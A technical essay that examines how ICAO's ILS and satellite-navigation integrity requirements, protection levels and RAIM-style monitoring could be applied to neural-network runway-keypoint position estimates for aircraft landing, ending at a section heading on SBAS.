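# Applying ILS and Satellite Navigation Integrity Requirements to Neural-Network Position Estimates for Landing

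## Runway guidance by radio, satellite and camera, and the terms used to judge it

An instrument approach brings an aircraft down towards a runway that its pilots may not yet see. A precision approach gives guidance both sideways and vertically, normally from one of two aids. The instrument landing system (ILS) sends out a pair of radio beams from near the runway, while satellite navigation lets a receiver on board compute its own position. Both must meet numerical limits on how large ordinary errors may be and how often a dangerous error may go unnoticed. Engineers are now developing another source of guidance, in which a neural network finds the runway in camera images and a geometric calculation turns the result into a position.

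Demand for camera guidance comes from runways that have no ILS and from airports where satellite signals are vulnerable. *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, describes how radio interference can interrupt those signals around airports while states cut back their ground-based aids. Airbus presented its Vision Landing Application for such cases in June 2026, and in *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) called it "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification".

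### ILS and satellite navigation

An ILS measures the aircraft's position as an angle from the approach path. The localizer, a transmitter at the far end of the runway, provides horizontal guidance by radiating a carrier wave modulated by two tones, at 90 Hz and 150 Hz. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, specifies in *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018) that, for someone facing the localizer from the approach end, the 150 Hz tone dominates on the right and the 90 Hz tone on the left. The receiver measures the difference in depth of modulation (DDM), which is the percentage modulation of the stronger tone minus that of the weaker, divided by 100. A DDM of zero means the aircraft is on the course line, and a DDM of 0.155 means it is at the edge of the course sector. A second transmitter, beside the runway near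 the touchdown point, provides vertical guidance in the same way, usually along a path 3 degrees above the horizontal.

According to *Chapter 1. Air Navigation* of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual for pilots, the full travel of the localizer needle, from hard left to hard right, spans 700 feet (213 m) at the runway threshold, and the glide path beam is 1.4 degrees deep. Since these are angles, the same needle deflection represents a larger deviation in metres further from the runway. With a localizer 3.3 km from the threshold, a full deflection to one side represents 107 m at the threshold but about 430 m when the aircraft is 10 km before it. Neither beam provides distance, which comes from separate marker beacons or ranging equipment.

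A satellite receiver does compute a position. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time of transmission, and the receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a range. The receiver's clock is never quite right, though, and an error of one microsecond shifts every range by 300 m. So the receiver treats its clock error as one more unknown:

$$\rho_i = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{s}_i \rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_i$$

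Here $\rho_i$ is the measured range to satellite $i$ (a "pseudorange", because it includes the clock error), $\mathbf{x}$ is the receiver's position, $\mathbf{s}_i$ the satellite's, $b$ the clock error, $c$ the speed of light and $\varepsilon_i$ the remaining error. The receiver needs four satellites because there are four unknowns, three coordinates and the clock error. With a fifth, it can check the ranges against each other. If no single position fits all five, at least one of them is faulty. This check is the core of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). With a sixth satellite, some receivers can also identify and exclude the faulty range.

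Without augmentation, satellite navigation errors may be corrected too slowly for a precision approach. The FAA warns that ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct an erroneous satellite transmission, whereas the final segment of a precision approach lasts about 150 seconds. Augmentation systems measure satellite errors from known points on the ground and send corrections and warnings to the aircraft. A satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS) covers a continent, using a network of reference stations and its own satellite broadcast, while a ground-based augmentation system (GBAS) serves one airport from an installation on the site.

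### Position from a camera image

The usual vision system works in two steps. A neural network first looks for keypoints, most often the four corners of the runway. In the pipeline of *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), the network returns several candidate runways, each with a bounding box, a confidence score and pixel coordinates for the keypoints, and a selection rule picks which one to use. The second step contains no learning. Published aeronautical data give the real coordinates of the corners, so a solver can look for the camera pose from which those corners would appear where the network found them. This is the perspective-n-point (PnP) problem. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, write it as a least-squares fit:

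$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\beta}} = \arg\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}} \sum_{k} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{y}}_k - \mathrm{proj}(\boldsymbol{\xi}_k \mid \boldsymbol{\beta}) \rVert^2_{\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k^{-1}}$$

The network outputs $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_k$, the estimated pixel position of keypoint $k$, and $\mathrm{proj}(\boldsymbol{\xi}_k \mid \boldsymbol{\beta})$ is the pixel position that the known runway point $\boldsymbol{\xi}_k$ would have if the camera were at pose $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. The network also outputs the covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k$, which gives uncertain keypoints less weight. A navigation filter can then combine the resulting position with measurements from other sensors, as in the landing system of *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026).

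As in satellite positioning, extra measurements allow a consistency check. Each keypoint contributes two numbers, so four corners give eight, against six unknowns (three for position, three for orientation). That leaves two for the check, or five if the aircraft's inertial system already supplies the orientation. But the camera equations are much more nonlinear than the range equations, which causes a kind of error that rarely affects satellite receivers. In a simulation in the survey *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), the solver started from a poor guess and settled on a wrong pose, even though all five points were noise-free and correctly matched. The mismatch between the measured and predicted points can be nearly as small for such a false solution as for the true one, so a consistency check may not catch it.

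Some networks estimate pose directly from the image, without a separate geometric step. The survey excludes them from its integrity framework on the grounds that no tools exist to guarantee their output. With the two-step design, an engineer can at least examine the geometry separately, so that only the keypoints remain unexplained.

### Categories I, II and III

Precision approaches fall into categories according to how low the aircraft may descend before the pilot must see something. That height is the decision height. EASA's *Annex I Definitions for terms used in Annexes II to VIII*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, defines it as the height at which the pilot must begin a missed approach unless the required visual reference is in sight. In practice the reference is some part of the approach lighting, the threshold, or the markings and lights of the touchdown zone. Each category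 also has a minimum runway visual range (RVR), the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights. The lowest values that the FAA authorises are these:

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft (60 m) | 2,400 ft (730 m), or 1,800 ft (550 m) with extra runway lighting or cockpit equipment |
| II | 100 ft (30 m) | 1,200 ft (365 m), or 1,000 ft (305 m) with automatic landing or head-up guidance |
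| IIIa | below 100 ft, or none | at least 700 ft (213 m) |
| IIIb | below 50 ft, or none | 150 ft (46 m) up to 700 ft |
| IIIc | none | no limit |

An excerpt in the pilots' forum thread *EASA documentation and guidelines here* gives ICAO's newer definition, which no longer divides Category III into A, B and C. Category III now covers any approach with a decision height below 30 m, or no decision height, and an RVR below 300 m, or no RVR limit.

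In Category I, the pilot takes over by eye at 200 feet and can catch a guidance error from there on. In Category II, the pilot can do this only from 100 feet. A Category III landing without a decision height does not require the pilot to see anything before touchdown, so its safety cannot depend on the pilot catching a guidance error by eye.

Unlike a radio receiver, a camera may not be able to pick up what it needs in the worst weather these limits allow. According to the FAA, an aircraft on the glide path is about 3,500 feet, or just over a kilometre, from the threshold when it reaches 200 feet. The lowest Category I visual range is about half that distance, so a visible-light camera that sees no further than the pilot would show approach lights but no runway corners. This comparison is rough because RVR describes the view along the runway, not down the slope. A vision system could therefore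 meet every Category I figure for position error and still be useless in much of the weather Category I is meant for, unless it used nearer keypoints or a sensor that sees through more fog.

### The performance terms

Standards define a navigation system's performance by its accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability. Accuracy is the position error that the system stays within 95% of the time in normal operation. It puts no limit on the error in the other 5%, so a system with an accuracy of 2 m might be wrong by 3 m or 300 m in those cases.

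Integrity deals with the large errors. It starts from the alert limit, the largest position error that an operation can tolerate without an alert, which for landing is on the order of ten metres. The time-to-alert is the longest permitted delay between an error becoming intolerable and the alert. An airliner on approach covers roughly 70 m every second, so even a short delay uses up a good part of the remaining flight path. Hazardously misleading information is a position error beyond the alert limit while the system reports that it is safe to use. Integrity risk is then

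$$P(\,|\text{error}| > \text{alert limit, and no alert within the time-to-alert}\,)$$

and the permitted value can be as low as about one in a billion landings for the most demanding operations.

Continuity risk is the probability that guidance available at the start of an operation is lost, or is withdrawn by an alert, before the operation ends. Thys and colleagues point out that for a precision approach the requirement covers only the last 15 seconds, and that satellite outages earlier in the approach count against availability. Availability is the fraction of time the system is usable and meets all its other requirements. There is a trade-off between integrity and continuity, because a monitor that alerts at the slightest sign of error will rarely miss a dangerous one but will also interrupt many approaches that were safe to continue.

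An aircraft in flight has no true position against which to measure its error, so satellite receivers compute a protection level, a bound that the true error may exceed undetected only with the permitted probability. If the protection level is within the alert limit, the crew may use the position; otherwise, the system raises an alert. For ILS, ICAO defines integrity through the probability of not radiating false guidance, and monitors in the ground installation check the beam. A camera system has no ground station to check its output, so the satellite method is the closer model.

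### One approach, four outcomes

In a hypothetical example, an aircraft descends on camera guidance with a vertical alert limit of 10 m. Its computed height is wrong by 2 m, and its protection level is 6 m. The error is within the protection level, as it should be, and the protection level is below the alert limit, so the system stays in use and the approach continues.

If haze then blurs the runway edges while the error stays at 2 m, the network's estimated uncertainty grows and the protection level rises to 14 m. That is above the alert limit, so the system raises an alert and the crew goes around or switches to another aid. The position estimate was still good, but nobody on board could have known that. The result is a loss of continuity, or of availability if the protection level was already too high before the approach began. Padding the protection level for safety makes these losses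 more likely.

Suppose instead that the error is 8 m and the protection level is 6 m. No alert sounds, and the aircraft lands normally because an 8 m error is tolerable. But the error has exceeded its bound, which is usually called misleading information. If errors should exceed the protection level only once in ten million approaches, the chance of seeing this even once in 500 test approaches is about 1 in 20,000. A single occurrence would therefore be strong evidence that the error model behind the bound is wrong, even if every landing was smooth.

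Finally, suppose the network places a runway corner on the edge of a taxiway, and the remaining corners happen to fit. The computed height is 15 m too great, but the protection level is still 6 m, so the autopilot follows the false height to a path 15 m too low. This is called hazardously misleading information. A large error alone does not meet the definition, because with a protection level of 18 m the system would have issued an alert for the same 15 m error. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* recommends plotting test data on the Stanford-ESA integrity diagram, which plots protection level against actual error and sorts every sample into these regions.

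### The missing error model

A protection level can be no better than its inputs, which are a model of ordinary errors and a probability for each kind of fault. Both exist for satellites. The Inside GNSS article *What commitments have the various constellation providers made to GNSS users* describes how ICAO sought formal integrity commitments from the organisations that run the satellites, including a stated standard deviation for the range error. Years of monitoring support the fault probabilities.

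Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable, calibrated fault model exists for the keypoints a trained network predicts. To start their calculation, they assume that each keypoint fails independently and with the same probability, and they leave measuring that probability to future work. Independence is the more doubtful of these two assumptions. The survey shows that overexposure shifts neighbouring image corners together, and glare on a wet runway could plausibly do the same to several keypoints at once.

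The network outputs an uncertainty for every keypoint, and engineers can test whether 95% of true positions fall inside the predicted 95% region. But that test concerns errors that happen one time in twenty, while the integrity requirement concerns errors that happen once in millions of approaches or less often. The survey adds that lighting can give every measurement its own error distribution, so a figure that held for one set of images may not hold for the next.

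The satellite standards also divide responsibility in a way that is hard to copy for a neural network. They set requirements for the signal in space, which is the guidance signal that reaches the aircraft, and assume a receiver without faults. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines (2023) reproduces this clause and notes that the fault-free receiver is only a means of defining performance. Manufacturers deal with receiver failures separately, through certification. Thys and colleagues apply the same split to vision, assuming that the measurement would be correct without a sensor or processing failure. But a neural network can place a runway corner on the taxiway even when the sensor and processor are working correctly. How often that happens depends on the runways, weather and light that the aircraft meets, so it cannot be estimated from hardware reliability figures.

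## What the standards require for each approach category

Annex 10 covers radio aids, so its figures do not apply directly to cameras. Anyone who wants to certify camera guidance has to borrow requirements from it, and it contains two sets. The satellite requirements limit the error in the aircraft's position, while the ILS requirements limit faults in a ground installation.

### Satellite guidance up to Category I

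ICAO sets signal-in-space requirements for Category I and for two less demanding grades of approach with vertical guidance, APV-I and APV-II:

| Requirement | APV-I | APV-II | Category I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95%) | 16 m | 16 m | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy (95%) | 20 m | 8 m | 6 m to 4 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 50 m | 20 m | 35 m to 10 m |
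| Integrity risk per approach | 2×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁷ |
| Time-to-alert | 10 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Continuity risk per 15 s | 8×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ |
| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.99 to 0.99999 |

The permitted integrity risk is the same in all three columns, but the vertical alert limit shrinks. A Category I system may therefore have to make undetected errors of more than 10 m as rare as an APV-I system makes undetected errors of more than 50 m. Meeting the 4 m accuracy figure is not enough to achieve this. A perfectly Gaussian vertical error that only just meets it still exceeds 10 m about once in a million samples. With one sample per approach, that is already five times the permitted integrity risk, unless a monitor catches some of those errors.

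Designers cannot freely choose values from the ranges in the Category I column. They may use a vertical alert limit above 10 m only after a safety analysis specific to their system, so designers of a new vision system should plan for 10 m. The 4 m accuracy figure is a conservative value derived from the ILS specifications. ICAO considers 0.99 the minimum availability for a system to be practical, but not enough for it to replace the existing non-satellite aids.

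These figures come from the 2018 edition, with amendments up to 2020. ICAO adopted Amendment 95 in March 2026, and it applies from 26 November 2026. CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), a notice from Fiji's civil aviation authority, lists new definitions of area navigation and related terms, and matching wording changes, but no changes to performance figures. Amendments 93 and 94 came in between, so an applicant for certification would still need the current consolidated text. Thys and colleagues, who cite the 2023 edition, use the same 2×10⁻⁷ figure.

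### ILS integrity and continuity levels

An ILS has two separate grades. Its facility performance category (I, II or III) describes the quality of the beams, and its level (1 to 4) describes how rarely the equipment radiates false guidance or stops radiating. These are the largest risks that ICAO permits at each level, for a localizer or a glide path transmitter taken singly:

| Level | False guidance, per landing | Loss of signal | Mean time between outages |
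|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not demonstrated, or short of Level 2 | not demonstrated, or short of Level 2 | – |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ | 4×10⁻⁶ in 15 s | 1,000 h |
| 3 | 0.5×10⁻⁹ | 2×10⁻⁶ in 15 s | 2,000 h |
| 4 | 0.5×10⁻⁹ | 2×10⁻⁶ in 30 s (localizer) or 15 s (glide path) | 4,000 h (localizer) or 2,000 h (glide path) |

Level 2 is usually paired with Category I, Level 3 with Category II and the less demanding Category III operations, and Level 4 with the full range of Category III. The permitted category also depends on the crew, aircraft, weather and runway, so these pairings aren't strict rules.

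An approach needs both transmitters, so their risks are added together. At Level 2, the total is 2×10⁻⁷ per landing for false guidance and 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds for loss of signal, the same as the satellite figures for Category I. At Levels 3 and 4, the total false-guidance risk is 10⁻⁹ per landing.

Nobody demonstrates these integrity figures by trial. ICAO says that a trial would take unacceptably long and that only rigorous design analysis can predict the integrity of the equipment. Continuity is different, since outages are frequent enough to count: the minimum evaluation for Level 2 is typically 1,600 operating hours, at a confidence of only 60%. For integrity, ICAO gives a formula that fits certain types of ILS:

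$$P = \frac{T_1 T_2}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 M_1 M_2}$$

$P$ is the probability that the transmitter radiates false guidance while the monitor is unable to detect it. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the mean times between failures of the transmitter and the monitor, $1/\alpha_1$ and $1/\alpha_2$ are the fractions of those failures that are dangerous, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the intervals between checks. For example, if each device fails once in 10,000 hours and one failure in ten is dangerous, checking the transmitter every 24 hours and the monitor every 40 hours gives a $P$ of 9.6×10⁻⁸, just within the Level 2 limit. Level 3 would require checking the transmitter about every hour and the monitor about every five hours, so in practice the checks would have to be automatic.

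In this calculation, neither the transmitter nor the monitor comes close to a failure rate of one in a billion. That figure comes from multiplying their individual failure rates, which is valid only if they fail independently. A vision system could in principle combine a neural network with a separate monitor in the same way. But if the monitor uses the same image as the network, glare that causes one to fail may cause the other to fail too, and the product would then be a poor estimate of the combined failure rate.

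### How the Category I risk figure is derived

Thys and colleagues explain how the satellite figures are derived. The derivation starts from a target of 10⁻⁸ accidents per approach, with an approach lasting 150 seconds. It assumes ten incidents for every accident, so the permitted rate is 10⁻⁷ incidents per approach. This is split equally between integrity and continuity, at 5×10⁻⁸ each.

The next step gives credit for the crew. Operational analyses suggest that only one integrity failure in seven, and one continuity failure in 2,000, develops into an incident, so the navigation system may fail more often than the incident budget alone would permit:

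$$\text{integrity: } 5\times10^{-8} \times 7 = 3.5\times10^{-7}$$

$$\text{continuity: } 5\times10^{-8} \times 2{,}000 = 10^{-4}$$

The two factors differ so much because a crew notices at once when guidance disappears and can often finish the approach by eye or go around, whereas false guidance looks correct until the crew can see outside the window that it is wrong.

The last step divides the risk between the aircraft's own equipment and everything outside it. Of the 3.5×10⁻⁷ for integrity, 2×10⁻⁷ goes to the outside share, which is the figure in the Annex 10 table, and about 10⁻⁷ goes to the on-board equipment. (The two shares add up to slightly less than the total, presumably because of rounding.) For continuity, the outside share is 8×10⁻⁵ per approach. This is ten times the 8×10⁻⁶ in the table, and a 150-second approach contains ten 15-second periods. The table's continuity figure therefore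 seems to be an average rate over the approach, as ICAO's note to the table also describes it, rather than a requirement on the last 15 seconds alone.

ICAO derives the Category III figures separately, using a risk tree in which 3×10⁻⁹ is the acceptable probability of losing the aircraft through a failure of outside guidance. Its worked example uses the Level 4 figures for the microwave landing system, an alternative to ILS that uses scanning beams. Two guidance elements at 0.5×10⁻⁹ each give an integrity risk of 10⁻⁹. This figure is not reduced for pilot intervention, on the assumption that in Category III the pilot cannot step in after an integrity failure. Dividing the continuity risk of 4×10⁻⁶ by 4,000, a factor taken from a study of approach accidents, gives another 10⁻⁹. The total is 2×10⁻⁹, which leaves a margin of 10⁻⁹.

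Category III therefore permits about 1/200 of the integrity risk that Category I permits, and most of this difference comes from the credit for recovery. Without the factors of ten and seven, the Category I figure of 2×10⁻⁷ falls to about 3×10⁻⁹, three times the Category III figure.

Using 2×10⁻⁷ for a vision system means also using the factor of seven, which nobody has measured for camera guidance. That factor could be too cautious. A visible-light camera can find the runway only when it is visible, so the crew can probably see it too and has more time to notice an error than in a radio approach through cloud. But the pilot and the camera look at the same scene, so low sun on a wet surface can confuse both, and crews have mistaken taxiways for runways. The factor may be much larger than seven for some failures and close to one for others, so a safety case would have to justify it separately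 for each kind of failure.

### Angular limits and limits in metres

An ILS transmitter radiates the same pattern to every aircraft. The ground equipment can control only the direction and width of the beams, so its tolerances are angular. The standard states the localizer limits in metres, but only at one reference point above the runway threshold. The monitor must act if the course line there shifts by more than 10.5 m in Category I, 7.5 m in Category II or 6 m in Category III. If the localizer is 3.3 km beyond the threshold, a 10.5 m shift at the threshold becomes 42 m when the aircraft is 10 km from the threshold. The glide path angle must stay within 7.5% of its nominal value in Categories I and II, and within 4% in Category III. An error of 7.5% moves the path by 4.5 m where the aircraft should be 60 m high, and by 22 m where it should be 300 m high.

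All aircraft receive the same beams, so a monitor on the ground can check the beams for all of them. When the monitor detects an excessive shift, it must shut down the signal or remove the guidance from it within 10, 5 or 2 seconds for Categories I, II and III respectively. Guidance must also stop if the monitor itself fails.

In satellite navigation, the same faulty range might shift one aircraft's computed position by 2 m and another's by 12 m, depending on which satellites each receiver uses and where they are in the sky. No ground station can determine the resulting position error for every aircraft, so each receiver has to compute its own protection level, in metres.

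A camera measures angles, like an ILS receiver, but its estimates have to be checked on board, as with satellite navigation. Each pixel corresponds to a direction, so a given pixel error causes a larger position error far from the runway than close to it. A fixed alert limit of 10 m would therefore be hardest to meet at long range, where the aircraft has the most time and height to recover. A vision standard could reasonably allow an alert limit that widens with distance, as the ILS tolerances effectively do. The notes to the satellite table leave some room for this, because they say the accuracy figures are those required at the lowest height of the operation.

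The ILS tolerances were derived less rigorously than the risk figures. According to the 1996 edition of ICAO's *Attachment C. Information and Material for Guidance*, the limits on bends in the beams are meant to keep an aircraft within 10 m laterally and 3 m vertically at a height of 30 m in Category I, 95% of the time. For Categories II and III, the targets are 5 m laterally and, at a height of 15 m, 1.2 m vertically. The same guidance says that monitor limits are chosen by judgement, backed by knowledge of the safety requirements. So although the 6 m limit has a long service record, no one calculated it from an accident target, and there is no strong reason for a vision standard to copy it exactly.

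Ground monitors sample the beams only at particular points. ICAO acknowledges that the quality of the signal elsewhere is "largely inferred", so inspectors must also test it from the air at regular intervals. Vehicles and taxiing aircraft can reflect and bend the beams, so airports keep traffic out of a critical area around the antennas and control it in a wider sensitive area. ILS integrity therefore depends partly on controlling the surroundings, which the formula for equipment failures does not cover.

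### Category III landings with GBAS

For Categories II and III, ICAO requires satellite systems to meet both the requirements in the table and a set of lower-level requirements in a technical appendix, rather than adding a column with a smaller alert limit. The lower-level requirements apply to the ground-based augmentation system (GBAS) under the name GAST D (GBAS approach service type D).

The lower-level requirements limit how often an error of a given size in an individual satellite range may get past the ground station's monitors. The aircraft maker then works out how the errors that the monitors might miss would affect the computed position and the autopilot, and shows that the aircraft still lands safely, mainly by simulating many automatic landings. One aircraft might tolerate a certain ranging error better than another because its autopilot responds more slowly or it uses the satellites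 differently.

GAST D also has stricter time limits. Below 200 feet, the receiver must raise an alert or change its service type if it goes 1.5 seconds without a required message from the ground. Above that height, the limit is 3.5 seconds. The receiver also smooths every range measurement over both 30 and 100 seconds. A drifting error affects the two smoothed values differently, so a growing difference between them can reveal the error.

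The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *OFA 01.01.01 GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report* (2015), produced under a European research programme on air traffic management, shows how a safety case can use this division of work. It set an integrity objective of 10⁻⁹ per landing. For the ground station, it relied on compliance with the ICAO standard, which was still a proposal at the time. For the aircraft, it cited a separate project that had simulated automatic landings and equipment failures.

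The assessment allows each cause of false guidance to use the whole 10⁻⁹, instead of a share of it, on the grounds that the causes are independent. This step is doubtful because the probabilities of independent rare events still add, so five causes at 10⁻⁹ each give a total of about 5×10⁻⁹. SESAR left the independence to be confirmed later, but confirming it would not lower the total. The same step would understate the total by more for a vision system, which has many possible causes of false guidance.

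For Category III, GAST D is probably a better model for vision than a fixed alert limit. A height error of 10 m is tolerable at 60 m if the pilot is about to take over, but could be catastrophic just before touchdown. The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. A corner that jumps for a single frame may hardly move a filtered position, but a smaller error that persists for five seconds can steer the aircraft off its path. A requirement on keypoint errors, followed by a demonstration of the landing, could account for both effects and would give the network supplier and the autopilot maker a clear interface.

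A GBAS ground station has receivers at surveyed positions, so it can calculate what each range should be and measure the error directly. An aircraft on approach cannot do this for its keypoints, because it could compute the true pixel position of a runway corner only if it already knew its own pose. A rule such as "the monitor may miss a corner error of five pixels at most once in 100,000 cases" would therefore be very hard to verify. GAST D would give vision a better form of requirement for Category III, but it would not supply the missing error model. For Category I, where the pilot takes over at 200 feet, the fixed alert limit is simpler and seems good enough.

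### What must be redefined for a neural network

The alert limits and the accident targets behind them can carry over unchanged, because an aircraft that is 15 m too low is in the same danger whichever sensor caused the error. The definitions of a fault and of when timing starts need more work.

Satellite navigation standards can assume a fault-free receiver because a receiver has a specification, and a test can show whether it turns a given signal into the right range. A network has no such specification for images, only examples. If "fault-free" meant that the network always finds the right corners, no network could meet the requirement. It makes more sense to call the equipment fault-free when the computer executes the trained network correctly, and to count the network's mistakes as part of its normal performance. Those mistakes then count toward the 2×10⁻⁷. ICAO's risk tree also assumes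 that the equipment has no design errors. A network's mistakes on healthy hardware are much closer to design errors than to random breakdowns, so the tree omits the most important type of failure.

It is also unclear where the equipment ends and the signal in space begins. Thys and colleagues propose the optical environment, meaning everything that affects the light between the runway and the camera, as the counterpart of the signal in space. Fog, poor illumination and reflections off the runway then fall outside the equipment, just as radio interference does. But they list feature detection errors both as failures of on-board image processing and as failures caused by the environment.

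The overlap matters because the navigation monitor in their scheme checks only for failures caused by the environment. Suppose a shadow across the threshold makes the network misplace two corners. If this is an environmental failure, the monitor has to catch it, and it counts against the 2×10⁻⁷. If it is an equipment failure, no navigation monitor covers it, and the manufacturer has to show that it is rare enough to fit within the aircraft's own 10⁻⁷ or so. With loose definitions, each side could leave the error to the other. It is safer to assign every wrong output from correctly working hardware to the monitored side, whether the shadow or the training data caused it.

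Even then, somebody has to be responsible for the signal. An airport or air navigation service maintains an ILS and can switch it off, but nobody currently guarantees how a runway will look to a camera. An airport can't control the sun or haze, but it could inspect its markings and report repainting or construction work, much as it protects the ILS critical area today. The published corner coordinates could also include a stated accuracy.

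Exposure time matters because the requirement is per approach, while a network produces an output for every frame. At ten frames per second, a 150-second approach contains 1,500 frames. If dangerous errors occurred independently in each frame, the permitted rate would be 2×10⁻⁷ divided by 1,500, or about 1.3×10⁻¹⁰ per frame. If an error always lasted for the whole approach, the permitted rate would be 2×10⁻⁷ per approach. Thys and colleagues make the second assumption. Real errors probably lie in between, since an error caused by a reflection might last three seconds and one caused by a misleading road beside the runway might last a minute. A developer therefore cannot reliably estimate integrity risk from a per-frame error rate without also measuring how long errors last.

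The same applies to time-to-alert. At 10 frames per second, six seconds is 60 frames, and the 2 seconds that ICAO allows a Category III localizer is 20 frames. A monitor could compare many frames before deciding, but this helps much less when errors persist from frame to frame. If 1% of frames were wrong at random, a majority vote over 20 frames would almost never fail. A reflection that lasts for three seconds, however, spoils 30 frames in a row, and the vote would then confirm the error. An airliner at 70 m/s on a 3-degree path descends about 22 m in six seconds, more than a third of its height at the Category I decision height. Image processing and filtering also take up part of those six seconds.

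For errors that come and go, the ILS rules are a better guide than the satellite table. The localizer's limit of 10, 5 or 2 seconds applies to the total time outside tolerance, including repeated excursions and any period without a signal while the equipment tries to recover. After that, ICAO intends the equipment to wait about 20 seconds before trying again to restore service. A network that repeatedly loses and finds a corner could pass a test that counts only consecutive bad frames. Under the ILS rule, all the bad frames would count towards one total, and a system that reached the limit would have to stay off for about 200 frames.

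## How satellite receivers calculate protection levels

A satellite receiver calculates a protection level from the positions of the satellites and a description of the possible errors in their signals. RAIM, SBAS, GBAS and advanced RAIM (ARAIM), a later design that extends RAIM to vertical guidance, all use the same linear equations. Their calculations differ mainly in whether the receiver deals with faults, as in RAIM and ARAIM, or a ground system does, as in SBAS and GBAS.

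### The shared linear model

The range equation is nonlinear, because distance depends on position through a square root. A receiver gets round this by starting from an approximate position, predicting the range to each satellite from there, and subtracting the predictions from the measurements. The differences depend almost linearly on how far the approximate position is from the true one:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{H}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v} + \mathbf{f}$$

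Here $\mathbf{z}$ contains the range differences for $N$ satellites, and $\mathbf{x}$ contains the four unknown corrections (east, north, up and clock). Each row of the geometry matrix $\mathbf{H}$ holds the direction to one satellite and a constant for the clock. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is ordinary noise, and $\mathbf{f}$ is the fault, which is zero for every healthy satellite. GPS satellites are at least about 20,000 km away, so even a 100 m error in the starting position causes a linearisation error of less than a millimetre.

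With more than four satellites, the ranges never agree perfectly, and the receiver looks for the best compromise. Weighted least squares gives each range a weight of $1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its error. With these weights on the diagonal of a matrix $\mathbf{W}$, the solution is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{S}\mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{S} = (\mathbf{H}^\top \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H})^{-1}\mathbf{H}^\top \mathbf{W}$$

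The vertical row of $\mathbf{S}$ contains a number $s_i$ for each satellite, which is the height error in metres that a 1 m error in that range would cause. If the range errors are independent, the standard deviation of the height is

$$\sigma_V = \sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2 \sigma_i^2}$$

Walter, Enge and Hansen, in *A Proposed Integrity Equation for WAAS MOPS*, point out that the computed position depends only on the relative sizes of the $\sigma_i$, while the protection level depends on their absolute size. (WAAS, the Wide Area Augmentation System, is the American SBAS, and MOPS are the minimum standards for receivers.) If every $\sigma_i$ is half what it should be, the position is unchanged, but the protection level is also half what it should be. A system can therefore pass every accuracy test and still have protection levels that are far too small.

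### RAIM and the residual test

RAIM checks how well the measurements agree with the computed position. The receiver first divides each measurement by its standard deviation, so that ordinary noise has the same size for every satellite, and then calculates the residual:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{H}\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{H}\mathbf{S})(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{f})$$

When there is no fault, the squared length of $\mathbf{r}$ follows a chi-square distribution with $N-4$ degrees of freedom. With ten satellites, it has six degrees of freedom and averages 6. The permitted rate of false alerts determines the threshold. For example, limiting false alerts to four in a million requires a threshold of about 35.

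A fault in one satellite increases both the position error and the residual, in a ratio that depends only on the geometry. This ratio is the slope:

$$g_i = \frac{\text{position error caused by a fault in satellite } i}{\text{length of the residual it causes}}$$

The most dangerous satellite is the one with the steepest slope, because a fault there moves the position a long way while barely disturbing the residual. To get a protection level, the receiver finds the residual length $\lambda$ at which the test would miss a fault with exactly the permitted probability. It multiplies $\lambda$ by the steepest slope and adds a margin for noise. In the form that Bruvik and colleagues use, this is

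$$PL = g_{\max}\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

In the ten-satellite example, the test triggers an alert when the residual is longer than about 5.9, the square root of 35. But noise can cancel part of a fault, so $\lambda$ has to be about 8.7 if the test is allowed to miss only one fault in a thousand.

A fault leaves no residual if it equals $\mathbf{H}\mathbf{d}$ for some displacement $\mathbf{d}$. The measurements are then $\mathbf{H}(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d})+\mathbf{v}$, which is exactly what healthy satellites would produce if the aircraft were displaced by $\mathbf{d}$. The receiver reports the displaced position, and no residual threshold can detect the fault. The FAA's *Phase II of the GNSS Evolutionary Architecture Study* (2010) gives a realistic example. GPS controllers use a set of parameters to describe how the Earth is oriented relative to the satellites' orbits. If those parameters are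 wrong, all the broadcast orbits are rotated by the same amount. The ranges are still consistent with each other, but the approach path no longer leads to the runway.

If faults could take any form, the protection level would be infinite. RAIM avoids this by assuming that at most one satellite is faulty at a time. It also assumes zero-mean Gaussian noise and a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour for all the satellites in use. Since the permitted risk is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the test may miss one fault in a thousand. RAIM does not monitor the risk of two simultaneous faults. The FAA panel accepted this for lateral guidance, where the alert limit is 556 m or more and two errors of that size at once are extremely unlikely, but not for vertical guidance, because nobody knew how often two satellites might have smaller errors that together shift the calculated height by 15 to 35 m.

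### SBAS and the fixed multiplier

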